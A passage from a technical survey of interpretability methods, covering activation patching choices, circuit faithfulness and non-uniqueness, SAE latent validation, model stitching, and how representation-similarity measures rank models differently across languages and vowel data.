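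In the full model, removing any one of these connections left accuracy at 99.8% or 99.9%. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, and removing all three had almost the same effect. Testing the connections by removing them one at a time would therefore make all three look unimportant. Whether a component is necessary depends on what else is still running. In the three-connection circuit, each connection must be essential, because cutting any of them separates the output from the input.

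### Choices inside a patching experiment

Zhang and Nanda tested how sensitive patching is to details that papers often treat as minor. In one experiment, they ran GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. They corrupted the subject of each prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower", either by swapping in a similar subject or by adding random noise to its token vectors. They then restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time, at every token position. The table gives the total effect at the subject's last token divided by the total effect at its middle tokens.

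| Corruption | Effect on probability | Effect on logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With random noise, the last token ranks above the middle ones by probability but below them by logit difference. This patching result comes from one model and one set of prompts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used noise and probability to support their well-known claim that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in early-to-middle MLP blocks at the last subject token. When Zhang and Nanda swapped in similar subjects instead of noise, the peak at those layers was much weaker by both output scores.

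For a single prompt with only two possible answers, probability and logit difference always give the same ranking of two patches, because one rises with the other. The rankings can differ when a researcher averages over prompts. Suppose corruption reduces the logit difference to −6 on one prompt and −1 on another. A patch at position A adds 2 to the logit difference on the second prompt and nothing on the first, while a patch at position B adds 3 on the first and nothing on the second. B raises the average logit difference more, by 1.5 compared with 1.0. But A raises the average probability by 0.23 and B by only 0.02, because the probability of the correct answer hardly changes when the wrong answer is far more likely.

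Probability can also miss components that hurt performance. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests on IOI, corruption had reduced the right name's average probability to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a fall of 0.027. A head known to favour the wrong answer produced a fall of 0.022 and went undetected. Logit difference, which has no such lower limit, did detect it.

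Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting the input by swapping in a similar prompt rather than adding noise, and measuring a patch's effect by logit difference rather than probability. Heimersheim and Nanda, writing later, broadly agree but advise computing several output scores and trusting logit difference most if they conflict. They add that logit difference can give false positives. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that only damages the model and flattens its predictions also raises the logit difference. Checking the two logits separately can reveal this. They also advise against using accuracy for exploratory work, because it changes only when a patch pushes an answer over a threshold.

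The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the output score. In IOI, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John", and most of Zhang and Nanda's patches on such prompts missed the heads that copy the right name to the output. When they corrupted the first mentions of the two names instead, almost every technique found all three of those heads. A patch can only find components that process what differs between the prompts, so two languages may appear to share a position with one pair of prompts but not with another.

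### Common components and common function

Patching can also test a whole circuit. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, treat a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks and whose edges are the connections between them. They keep a circuit's edges intact and give all other edges their activations from a corrupted prompt. If m is the resulting performance, b the full model's performance on clean prompts and b′ its performance on corrupted ones, then

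faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

This score has the same form as the effect of a single patch. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's performance, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted model.

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 32,491 edges, and patching each one separately is slow. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients instead. It multiplies the difference between an edge's corrupted and clean activations by the rate at which the loss changes with the receiving component's input. Earlier work judged this method by how much its circuits overlapped with those researchers had found by hand.

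Hanna and colleagues show that node overlap can be misleading. The smallest circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the known IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. On a second task, completing a phrase such as "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, the equivalent circuit reached 51%. A circuit can contain the right nodes but lack the right edges between them. On a task about matching verbs to subjects, the method's circuits failed because they omitted one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP block.

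Overlap between circuits still helps predict how well they work on each other's tasks. Hanna and colleagues ran the circuit for each of nine tasks on the other tasks, and found a correlation of 0.86 between faithfulness and the IoU of the circuits' nodes. Much of this correlation comes from the extremes, since nearly disjoint circuits tend to fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones tend to succeed. Intermediate overlap is a weaker guide. The circuits for naming a word's category and for naming a capital's country had an IoU of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. IoU cannot represent this difference because it is the same in both directions.

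In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found the opposite mismatch, with little overlap but similar function. They gave three vision-language models five tasks, such as counting objects, each in an image version and a text version. For each version, they looked for the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 80%, built from individual MLP neurons and attention heads at specific positions. They divided each circuit into three parts: the data positions, which hold the image or its text equivalent; the query positions, which hold the question; and the last position, where the model produces its answer.

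They rescaled IoU so that random circuits of the same sizes score 0 and identical circuits score 1. The image and text circuits overlapped by 12% on average at the query positions and 38% at the answer position, with almost no overlap at the data positions. They then swapped corresponding parts of the two circuits, one part at a time, and measured faithfulness again. On a scale where random components score 0 and the original circuit scores 1, swapping the query or answer parts lowered the score only slightly, but swapping the data parts lowered it to about 0.

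| Positions | Overlap of components | Result of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Data | almost none | about as bad as random components |
| Query | 12% | faithfulness stays high |
| Answer | 38% | faithfulness stays high |

These swaps exchange sets of components, not activations. When Nikankin and colleagues insert the image circuit's query part into the text circuit, the model still processes the text prompt, but a different selection of heads and neurons keeps its normal activations. The result shows that both selections are good enough for the text task, but not that an activation from an image run would work in a text run, which is what exchangeability under patching requires.

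The data positions are also harder to compare fairly. A word in a list has no single counterpart among an image's patches, so Nikankin and colleagues ignored exact data positions and treated each component as active at all of them. This step could explain some of the failure, but the near-zero overlap was also calculated without exact positions and suggests a real difference.

In a further experiment, they moved activations between layers, not between images and text. Copying the activations of image tokens from later layers into earlier ones raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about a third of the gap with the text tasks. Similar patches on the text versions brought smaller gains in about 79% of cases, which suggests that extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. However, they chose the best layers for each model and task,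 so some of the gain may come from that search.

### Many circuits for one task

Low overlap between an image circuit and a text circuit is evidence of different mechanisms only if repeated searches on the same task find the same circuit. Chen and colleagues show that repeated searches often find different ones. They searched mostly for sheaves, which are circuits that must perform a task with every other edge set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Two of the resulting IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each had 100% accuracy but shared only 96 edges, an IoU of 4.1%.

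Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from 32,491 edges, would share about 46 edges, an IoU of 1.9%. The circuits overlap about twice as much, which is still very little for two circuits that perform the same task perfectly. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance.

The overlap between repeated searches depends heavily on the method. For IOI, the table compares the edges that appeared in every run with those that appeared in at least one. The number of runs may differ between methods, so the percentages are best compared within a method.

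| Search method | What replaces removed activations | In every run | In any run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, random seeds | zeros | 20 | 6,560 | 0.3% |
| DiscoGP, with overlap penalty | zeros | 11 | 7,382 | 0.1% |
| ACDC, varied order of heads | zeros | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| ACDC, varied order of heads | activations from corrupted prompts | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| Edge Pruning, scored on the task answer | activations from corrupted prompts | 35 | 644 | 5% |
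| Edge Pruning, scored on all next-token probabilities | activations from corrupted prompts | 226 | 787 | 29% |

ACDC removes edges that have little effect, one at a time, while DiscoGP and Edge Pruning learn which edges to keep. For ACDC, replacing removed activations with those from corrupted prompts instead of zeros raised the ratio from 4% to 29%. For Edge Pruning, requiring the circuit to match all the model's next-token probabilities, instead of only giving the right answer, raised it from 5% to 29%. Fewer circuits qualify under a stricter definition of "the same behaviour".

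Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no single privileged circuit. Their theoretical argument treats the output as a sum of contributions from many edges. A circuit needs only enough of these contributions to keep the right answer ahead of the wrong one. Even 30 edges have about 30 million subsets of ten, so some subsets with few edges in common will have nearly the same sum.

However, the 20 circuits found with the overlap penalty had 11 edges in common. Each circuit used only about 3% of the model's edges, so random selection would almost never put even one edge in all 20. The 11 edges performed the task with over 90% accuracy when everything else was set to zero. Chen and colleagues extracted the three-connection chain from this set and found that a search that excluded the chain could not reach 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole.

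They answer by splitting IOI prompts into two versions, according to which name comes first. For each version separately, they found sparse circuits that worked well without any of the three connections. The chain is therefore nearly indispensable for a sparse circuit that must handle both name orders, but not for one that handles a single order. Whether the circuits share a common core depends on how broadly a researcher defines the task.

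Nikankin and colleagues used random circuits as the baseline for the 12% overlap between image and text circuits at query positions. A more informative baseline would be the overlap between two circuits for the same version of a task, found with different prompts. If those also overlapped by only 12%, the low figure would reflect the search method instead of a difference between images and text. This is a realistic possibility, because Chen and colleagues found that edge attribution patching gave different IOI circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts. However, their main results come from GPT-2, and mostly from experiments that replaced removed activations with zeros, so they do not show how stable the vision-language circuits are.

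### Latents that match but never activate

Resemblance and function can also differ for single features. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a tiny synthetic model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions. The model represented 22 of them well, and Bal paired each of those with the SAE latent whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign. For each pair, Bal then presented inputs that contained only that feature, set the latent to zero, and divided the fall in the feature's output by the average change in the other features. Bal calls this ratio ablation specificity.

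Across a well-trained SAE and a deliberately poor one, the correlation between cosine similarity and the logarithm of specificity was 0.657. Closer matches tended to have more specific effects, but there were large exceptions. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents, including one with a cosine similarity of 0.92, never activated when their feature was present, so zeroing them on those inputs could not change anything.

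In a repeat with stricter control of randomness, the correlation among latents that activated was 0.859 for the good SAE and 0.471 for the poor one. Cosine similarity was thus less reliable for the poor SAE, where a check was most needed. The good SAE also had two matches with cosines above 0.999 that never activated. In both cases, the synthetic model stored two features in opposite directions along one axis, and the SAE learned one latent for the whole axis. The encoder lets only positive values through, so the latent activated for one feature and never for the other.

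Those two matches depend on ignoring the sign. Their true cosine is close to −1, so a signed comparison would reject them. They also show that tests of reading and writing can disagree. In five such pairs, ablating the latent had exactly zero effect on one feature, yet the latent could still control that feature, since forcing it to a negative value produced the feature with high specificity.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts. Only seven had a close match, and one of those matches never activated. The study is too limited to estimate how often the problem occurs in practice, since it has a single author, a synthetic main experiment and only seven matches in a real model. It does show that a high cosine between directions doesn't guarantee that a latent activates for the right inputs. Any claim that latents from two dictionaries do the same thing needs the same check.

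### The objection from unnatural states

A patched model may be in a state that no real prompt would produce. Its output could then reflect how it handles abnormal states more than how it normally works, which could mislead a test of sharing. Suppose two components have equal values on every real prompt, a = b, and a later layer outputs a + 10|a − b|. Both values are 1.0 for an English prompt and 1.2 for its French translation. Patching both from French to English changes the output by 0.2. Patching only a creates a mismatch and changes the output by 2.2. A researcher who patched components one at a time would conclude that French and English do not share them.

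Zhang and Nanda found evidence of such disruption in GPT-2, where adding noise to a prompt damaged more than the information the experiment was meant to remove. On normal IOI prompts, the heads that copy the right name gave it an average of 58% of their attention. When they corrupted a prompt by swapping names, these heads behaved as usual, with the names' roles reversed. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention between the right name (26%) and the wrong one (21%). Restoring an earlier group of heads fully recovered the answer after a swap (a normalised effect of 1.04), but only about half recovered it after noise (0.49).

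Setting activations to zero can take a model even further from normal operation, and the three-connection IOI circuit may be an example. Its one attention head receives no information to direct its attention, so it must attend equally to all earlier tokens, and the repeated name counts twice. Zhang and Nanda list a head with the same layer and number as one of two that hurt IOI performance in the intact model. If that head suppresses the names it attends to, it would suppress the repeated name most and leave the correct name ahead. This would explain how such a small circuit can reach 86.7% accuracy, but the shortcut need not resemble what the full model does. This explanation is inferred from the circuit's structure and would need its own test.

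Patching from similar, natural prompts reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the mixture of two runs can still be unnatural. A large change in output could come from a real difference between the activations or from the effect of an unfamiliar mixture on the model. When a swap changes almost nothing, the unfamiliar mixture is a less likely explanation, provided a control patch shows that the activation matters and that other components have not compensated. Patching is therefore better at supporting claims of sharing than at ruling them out. Before concluding that two activations are not exchangeable, researchers can patch related components together and check whether the patched activations stay within the normal range.

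### Stitching two models together

Direct patching between two separate models usually fails because their neurons do not correspond. Model stitching instead connects the early layers of model A to the later layers of model B through a simple trained map, usually linear, while keeping the rest of both models fixed. If the combined model performs nearly as well as B, the map can recover what B's later layers need from A's representation.

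How well stitching works can depend on its direction. Suppose A's layer carries two independent signals, u and v, with equal variance, while B's layer carries only u. Stitching A into B works perfectly because the map can discard v. If A's later layers compute u + v, stitching B into A can recover only half of the variance in the output, because v is missing. Linear CKA between the two layers is 0.71 and the mean canonical correlation is 1 in both directions, so neither shows which model could use the other's activations.

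The map also determines what counts as shared. A linear map can undo rotation and stretching, so two representations can pass a stitching test even though swapping their activations directly would fail. A more flexible map might learn part of the task itself, so the combined model could succeed even if A contributed little. Stitching from an untrained copy of A gives a baseline, since any performance the copy also achieves cannot come from what A learned.

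## How far rankings change in real comparisons

The constructed positions P and Q show that two measures can rank the same candidates in opposite orders. To find out how often this happens with real models, researchers apply several measures to the same material and compare the results. The measures agree closely in some studies and hardly at all in others, depending on which measures and candidates the researchers include.

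### Four measures of sharing between languages

Holmström and colleagues compared 21 language models from five families, with between 125 million and 14 billion parameters. The BLOOM, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families learned from text in many languages. The OPT family learned almost entirely from English and serves as a baseline. Besides CKA, the team used three measures:

- Average neuron correlation compares each neuron's activations on sentences in one language with its activations on their translations. The score is the average absolute correlation over all neurons.
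- Mixture dominance (λ) keeps the principal components that account for 98% of the variance and fits one Gaussian distribution to each language's tokens. The score is the share of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own.
- Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO) finds each token's five nearest neighbours among the 100,000 tokens sampled from all ten languages. For each language, B is the share of tokens with at least three other languages among their neighbours, and R is the share of the other nine languages that appear in any of its tokens' neighbour lists. The score is 2BR/(B + R), averaged over languages.

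CKA and neuron correlation are averages over layers and language pairs, while λ and ILO come from the layer where each is highest.

As an external criterion, the team used each model's transfer score, which is its average result in other languages after fine-tuning on English examples. They tested every model in up to nine other languages on five tasks: reading comprehension, inference between sentences, commonsense questions, topic classification and finding answers in a passage. The table shows pairs of models that at least two measures rank in opposite orders, with the first model's score before the slash.

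| Models | CKA | Neuron correlation | λ | ILO | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M / Qwen3-8B | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.38 / 0.66 | 0.21 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.63 | 0.44 / 0.67 |
| BLOOM-7.1B / XGLM-4.5B | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.79 / 0.03 | 0.40 / 0.44 | 0.60 / 0.55 |
| BLOOM-560M / XGLM-4.5B | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.38 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.03 | 0.25 / 0.44 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B / SmolLM3-3B | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.65 |

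In the first row, only CKA ranks BLOOM-560M higher, by 0.03. The measures disagree much more in the second row. BLOOM-7.1B shares a great deal between languages according to λ, and XGLM-4.5B shares almost nothing, but ILO is slightly higher for XGLM-4.5B. The transfer scores rank the two models in the same order as λ but differ by only 0.05, so λ greatly exaggerates the difference.

### What anisotropy does to the scores

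Holmström and colleagues trace the disagreement to anisotropy, the concentration of activations in a narrow cone or a few high-variance directions. In every model with a high λ, two directions, the minimum the method allows, accounted for 98% of the variance at the layer where λ peaked, although these layers had between 1,024 and 5,120 neurons. XGLM-4.5B needed 1,702 directions at its peak ILO layer, so λ can describe subspaces of very different dimensions in different models.

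To see what the plane leaves out, the team trained linear classifiers to identify which of the ten languages an activation came from. With the full activations, accuracy was at least 96% at every layer of every model. At layers where λ was high, accuracy fell to about 10%, the chance level, with only the high-variance directions. With only the discarded directions, it was 96–99%. These models still encoded the language, but in directions that λ ignores.

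This also explains why the highest scores are about 0.90. If the plane contains no information about language, each token's own distribution should fit best about one time in ten, giving a λ of about 0.90. Qwen3-8B scores 0.90 and SmolLM3-3B 0.89. These scores show that the languages overlap in the dominant directions, but they don't show that translations lie close together.

ILO has a similar weakness, because it counts neighbours from other languages whether or not they mean the same thing. If all 100,000 tokens were scattered at random, about 93% would have neighbours from at least three other languages, and ILO would be about 0.96. A high score is therefore evidence of shared meaning only if other evidence shows that the neighbourhoods are meaningful. Transfer results provide some of that evidence.

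The anisotropy explanation is less convincing for CKA. CKA scores ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73 across the 21 models, and Holmström and colleagues attribute this small range to the narrow cone. But such a cone comes largely from an offset shared by all activations, and CKA removes any constant offset by centring the activations first. Dominant high-variance directions could still affect CKA. Chance levels could also narrow the range, since the scores are uncalibrated and come from 1,012 sentences. OPT-6.7B spreads its variance over thousands of directions, which could give it a higher chance level than Qwen3-8B and hide part of the difference between them. Shuffling the translations would test whether chance levels have this effect.

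ILO was much less sensitive to the offset. Subtracting the average activation from every token changed a model's peak ILO by at most 0.010. With ILO calculated from sentence averages instead of tokens, the same subtraction changed the peak by up to 0.127, so this stability depends on using tokens.

### Which scores go with transfer

The next table gives each measure's rank correlation with the transfer scores. The within-family test shuffles transfer scores only among models of the same family, so differences between families cannot produce a significant result.

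| Measure | All 21 models | Controlling for model size | Tasks with a significant correlation | Within-family p-value | Without OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 | 0.78 |
| Neuron correlation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 | 0.66 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

ILO is the only measure that passes every check, but in the published scores, ILO and transfer rank 20 of the 210 model pairs in opposite orders. Half of those 20 pairs include XGLM-7.5B, which has the lowest ILO (0.24) but the highest transfer score (0.60) in its family. BLOOM-7.1B has the same transfer score with an ILO of 0.40. Within the XGLM family, the correlation between ILO and transfer is −0.10.

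Holmström and colleagues recommend ILO because it withstands their controls, but they say that this does not validate it as a measure of sharing. Models in a family have similar designs and training data, so the 21 models are closer to five independent cases. Diverse training data could raise both ILO and transfer without either causing the other. ILO may also have an advantage because it resembles the criterion, transfer, which depends on how languages mix locally. The team replies that one could say the same of λ, which did much worse. All the models generate text from left to right, and all ten languages are well represented in training data, so the results may not extend to other designs or rarer languages.

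Another limitation of the transfer score is that it rises with general ability, because it averages results in the other languages instead of measuring how much of a model's English performance carries over. Controlling for the number of parameters removes only part of this effect, because the amount of training data also differs between models. Qwen3 models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens and BLOOM models on 350 billion.

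CKA does better at ranking languages within a model than at ranking models. For each model, the team correlated nine languages' similarity scores with their transfer results. The median correlation was 0.77 for neuron correlation with English, 0.68 for ILO and 0.47 for CKA with English. The CKA correlation was positive in 18 of the 21 models. CKA may be more informative within a model because the comparison avoids differences in layer width and training between models.

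The choice of measure also affects when sharing seems to begin during training. In BLOOM-1.1B, λ rose from 0.13 to 0.79 between training steps 10,000 and 100,000, and ILO also rose. CKA and neuron correlation, however, were already substantial in the middle layers at the earliest checkpoints.

### Speech models and a known arrangement of vowels

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, found much closer agreement between measures. They studied how well speech models represent vowels, which can be checked against an external criterion. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, place every vowel on a plane whose axes follow the tongue's height and front-to-back position. Standard signal processing can estimate formants from a recording without using the models being tested.

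For each of 15 languages, Khaous and Wisniewski averaged a model's activations over all instances of each vowel category, such as the vowel in "see". They then compared the arrangement of the categories in the model with their arrangement on the plane, using representational similarity analysis (RSA), CKA and Procrustes similarity. RSA correlates the rank order of the distances between categories in the two arrangements.

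The 27 representations included eight pretrained speech and audio models, four audio compression models and four sets of acoustic measurements that involve no learning. The other 11 were controls: nine networks with random weights, and an image model given pictures of the sound at two frame rates. The median RSA score was 0.90 for the pretrained speech and audio models, 0.85 for acoustic measurements of the sound spectrum, 0.50 for the random networks and 0.33 for the image model.

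The following table shows the rank correlations between the orders that the measures produced.

| Measures | All 27 representations | 16 without controls | 16 without controls, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.967 | 0.909 | 0.635 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.944 | 0.779 | 0.785 |

If the scores are roughly normal, a Spearman correlation of 0.97 means two measures rank about 8% of pairs in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.78 means about 21%, and 0.64 about 27%. Much of the agreement in the first column comes from the gap between trained models and controls. All three measures also score the pretrained models higher than the spectral measurements, by 6.7% to 9.4% of the distance from the random networks to a perfect score.

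These measures may agree better than those in the language study partly because they are more alike. All three compare the overall arrangement of the same categories, and none depends on nearest neighbours or on matching individual neurons. They also compare every model with the same two-dimensional plane, whereas the language study compared each model's languages with each other.

### When the choice of items matters more than the measure

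Khaous and Wisniewski argue that researchers have paid too much attention to choosing measures and too little to choosing what to compare. They drew 500 random sets of five from the 28 English vowel categories in their data. For each set, they calculated the difference in RSA score between HuBERT, a pretrained speech model, and a spectral representation. HuBERT scored 0.0545 higher on average, but the difference varied by an average of 0.146 between two random sets.

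HuBERT's average lead was almost the same with five categories (0.055) as with all 28 (0.059), but it varied more between sets when there were fewer categories. With five categories, the standard deviation was 0.144, so if the results were normally distributed, the spectral representation would lead in about 35% of sets. The same calculation gives about 10% with 12 categories and less than 1% with 20. Some random sets are less realistic than any language's actual vowels, but limiting the draws to sets with a realistic spread only lowered the standard deviation for five categories from 0.144 to 0.113.

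Other choices made before computing any similarity also affected the models unequally:

- Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by 0.03. The lead of a strong speech model over its untrained counterparts fell from 0.317 to 0.224.
- In Polish, the only language where the spectral representation led, excluding vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds cut its lead from 0.047 to 0.002.
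- Reporting each model at its best layer favours deep models, and Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this accounts for 46% of the typical reported margin.

The choice of what to compare affects the size of the differences more than the choice of measure does, but it doesn't always affect rankings more. In the next table, which uses English vowels, the first three rows compare rankings from two random sets of categories, and the last row compares rankings from two measures.

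| What changes | All 27 representations | 16 without controls |
|---|---|---|
| The set of 20 categories | 0.969 | 0.921 |
| The set of 14 categories | 0.926 | 0.838 |
| The set of 5 categories | 0.539 | 0.313 |
| The measure, from RSA to Procrustes | 0.872 | 0.635 |

Changing the set of vowel categories changes the ranking less than switching from RSA to Procrustes when the set has 14 categories, but more when it has five. Khaous and Wisniewski make this distinction and note that Spanish, Mandarin and Polish have about as few vowel categories as the smallest sets.

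Rankings of languages were less stable than rankings of models when the method of calculating distances changed. The two rankings of the 27 representations had a correlation of 0.93, but the two rankings of the 15 languages had a correlation of only 0.43. Claims that a model represents one language better than another are therefore especially sensitive to such choices of method.

The results for different sets of categories come from English alone, because no other language in the study has enough vowels, and the effect sizes may be specific to vowels. A comparison of translated prompts has no categories to merge, because each row is a single prompt. Researchers must still choose the prompts and languages, however, and ILO depends directly on which languages are available to supply neighbours.

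### Benchmarks with many measures

Other studies have tested whether any one measure is best across many criteria. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) applies six tests to 24 measures, using language models, image models and networks that process graphs. In two of the tests, similarity should be lower between models that differ more in accuracy or in their output probabilities. Three others group models by how they were trained, and similarity should be higher within a group than between groups. The groups differ in how many training labels were random, how reliably an artificial shortcut in the data revealed the right answer, or how heavily the training inputs were altered. In the last test, similarity should fall as layers of one network get further apart.

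The table shows results for BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A perfect score is 1 in every row. Neighbour IoU is the intersection over union of two nearest-neighbour lists.

| Test | CKA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Neighbour IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.48 | 0.47 | −0.32 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
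| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Altered inputs | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Order of layers | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

PWCCA has a perfect score on the layer-order test but the lowest score of the four measures on every other test. A researcher who validated measures only by their ability to match layers would choose PWCCA, even though the result of any other test would be a reason to reject it.

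Across all tests, datasets and architectures, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and 11th for graph networks. Neighbour IoU did best on image models. CKA came first for language more through consistent results than by winning individual tests. In the BERT example, at least one of the other 23 measures beat it on each test.

Small details of a measure also mattered. ReSi includes two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first rescale both representations to the same overall size. On the random-label test for BERT, the distance scored 0.49 with rescaling and 0.86 without it. Klabunde and colleagues tested only the last hidden layer. They also note that two models can behave identically but work differently inside, so even a well-designed test may not have a single right answer.

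Wu and colleagues instead judged similarity measures by how well they separate families of models. They compared 35 image models trained on the same dataset, grouped into families by architecture and training method. Their main score, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the similarity values. It was 3.95 for RSA and 3.91 for CKA, but only 1.55 for PWCCA and 1.02 for SVCCA.

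Three other measures first fit a map from one model to the other, and the more freedom the map had, the worse they separated families. The measure that matches individual neurons scored 3.59, Procrustes (which allows rotations) scored 2.96, and unrestricted linear prediction scored 2.09. Wu and colleagues leave open the possibility that different families contain the same linearly accessible information. If they do, a measure of that information should not separate them, so the lower scores are not necessarily errors.

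Combining the measures into a single network of similarities raised d′ to 12.42. The method reinforces links that several measures support and weakens isolated ones, so it tends to sharpen groups. A higher d′ therefore shows clearer separation, but it isn't independent evidence that the combined score is closer to the truth.

Bo and colleagues tested whether models with similar representations also behave similarly, comparing 19 image models on 20 datasets by their accuracy, the images they got wrong and the categories they confused. CKA and Procrustes agreed best with behavioural similarity, while linear prediction, which is widely used in neuroscience, agreed only moderately. On one dataset, Procrustes clearly separated trained models from untrained ones, while the measure that matches neurons was best at separating architectures. A trained convolutional network could therefore be more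 similar to a trained transformer under Procrustes, but more similar to an untrained convolutional network under the neuron-matching measure.

No measure performs best in all of these studies, and Ding and colleagues had already found the same when comparing three measures. CKA does well at separating image-model families and predicting their behaviour, but it ranks eighth for image models in ReSi and last at predicting transfer between languages.

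### When reversals are likely

Reversals are most likely when candidates have similar scores. CKA scores for all 21 language models fall within a range of 0.15, so small errors or changes in method can reorder many of them. In the vowel study, the measures agreed less after the controls were removed, which left mostly stronger candidates. A study that includes untrained networks can therefore report high agreement between measures even if they rank the models of interest differently.

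Strong anisotropy can reverse the ranking of two models even when their scores start far apart. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced the number of directions needed to explain 98% of the variance at BLOOM-560M's peak layer from 20 to two. The model's λ rose from 0.21 to 0.84, passing the untuned BLOOM-7.1B's 0.79, but its ILO rose only from 0.25 to 0.37 and stayed below BLOOM-7.1B's 0.40. CKA and neuron correlation hardly changed.

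With few inputs, scores are coarse as well as noisy. Five vowel categories give only ten pairwise distances, so RSA scores can change only in steps of about 0.012, and four models in the vowel study had exactly the same score. Using few inputs also raises the CKA score expected by chance, by amounts that can differ between candidates.

Changing the unit of comparison can have an even larger effect. When Holmström and colleagues calculated λ from sentence averages instead of tokens, it fell to zero at every layer of every BLOOM model, so BLOOM-7.1B no longer ranked above XGLM-4.5B. ILO ranked the models almost identically with either unit (correlation 0.95). They argue that units do not explain the disagreement between measures, because CKA and neuron correlation use the same sentence averages but have very different correlations with transfer. That rules out units as the only cause, but the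 change in λ shows that the choice of unit can still change a ranking.

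## Is a definition of sharedness a discovery or a convention?

Two researchers can agree on every score in a study and still disagree about which of two models shares more between languages, because they trust different measures that rank the models in opposite orders. They could look for the correct definition of "shared", assuming that the networks themselves determine it, or treat the definition as a convention that an author chooses and has to defend. The case for a convention is stronger, but only if critics can challenge the author's choice, because some definitions don't suit their purpose and a few aren't useful for any purpose.

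### What a stated convention is

A stated convention is a rule for using the word "shared" that an author chooses, publishes and justifies by the purpose it serves. Suppose an engineer wants to correct a fact in English and have the correction carry over to French. She might call a position shared if it passes two patching tests. A patch from the French translation must change the logit difference by less than 10% of the gap between the two answers, and a patch from a prompt with a different answer must change it by more than 50%. In the earlier Colosseum and Louvre example, the subject passes both tests, the last token fails the first, and the verb fails the second.

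Nothing in the network makes 10% the right limit. But once the engineer has chosen it, whether the subject passes and whether the rule serves her purpose are both empirical questions, and she can be wrong about either. If corrections at the positions that pass do not carry over to French, she has a reason to change the rule.

A convention of this kind can be a bad one even if everyone follows it, unlike a rule about which side of the road to drive on. For example, a rotation-invariant measure is a bad choice for questions about individual neurons because it does not distinguish one neuron from a mixture of several.

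Operationalism, the view that a concept means no more than its measurement procedure, rules out that criticism. For an operationalist, CKA and patching define two separate concepts, and neither procedure can mismeasure its own. A stated convention specifies the purpose separately from the procedure, so the procedure can fail to serve that purpose. For example, two unrelated representations of a wide layer can have a linear CKA of 0.93 when it is computed on only 300 prompts. An operationalist has to accept that they are highly similar in the CKA sense, while a researcher who wants to know whether translations correspond can say that the procedure has failed.

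Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. Khaous and Wisniewski's vowel study shows how it can be lost. They included Russian because its unstressed vowels are heavily reduced. But researchers routinely discard very short vowels, whose resonances are hard to estimate, and this filter removed more of the data in Russian than in any other language. The calculation still gave a score for Russian, but without the reduced vowels, the score no longer covered what the researchers wanted to test.

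The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague concept with a precise one "explication". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he wanted the new concept to be exact and to preserve the intended uses of the old one. The two concepts need not apply to all the same things, and Carnap wrote that "considerable differences are permitted" where they serve the purpose. By this standard, a definition that excludes the verb in the patching example is acceptable even if some people would call the verb shared.

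Maher's *A Conception of Inductive Logic* uses explication to defend a precise concept of probability. Maher argues that because he stipulates the concept, the usual complaints that such probabilities are arbitrary or do not exist no longer apply. The same defence protects a definition of sharedness from the objection that it isn't what "shared" really means, but a critic can still show that the definition does not serve its author's purpose.

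### Why similarity depends on a choice of properties

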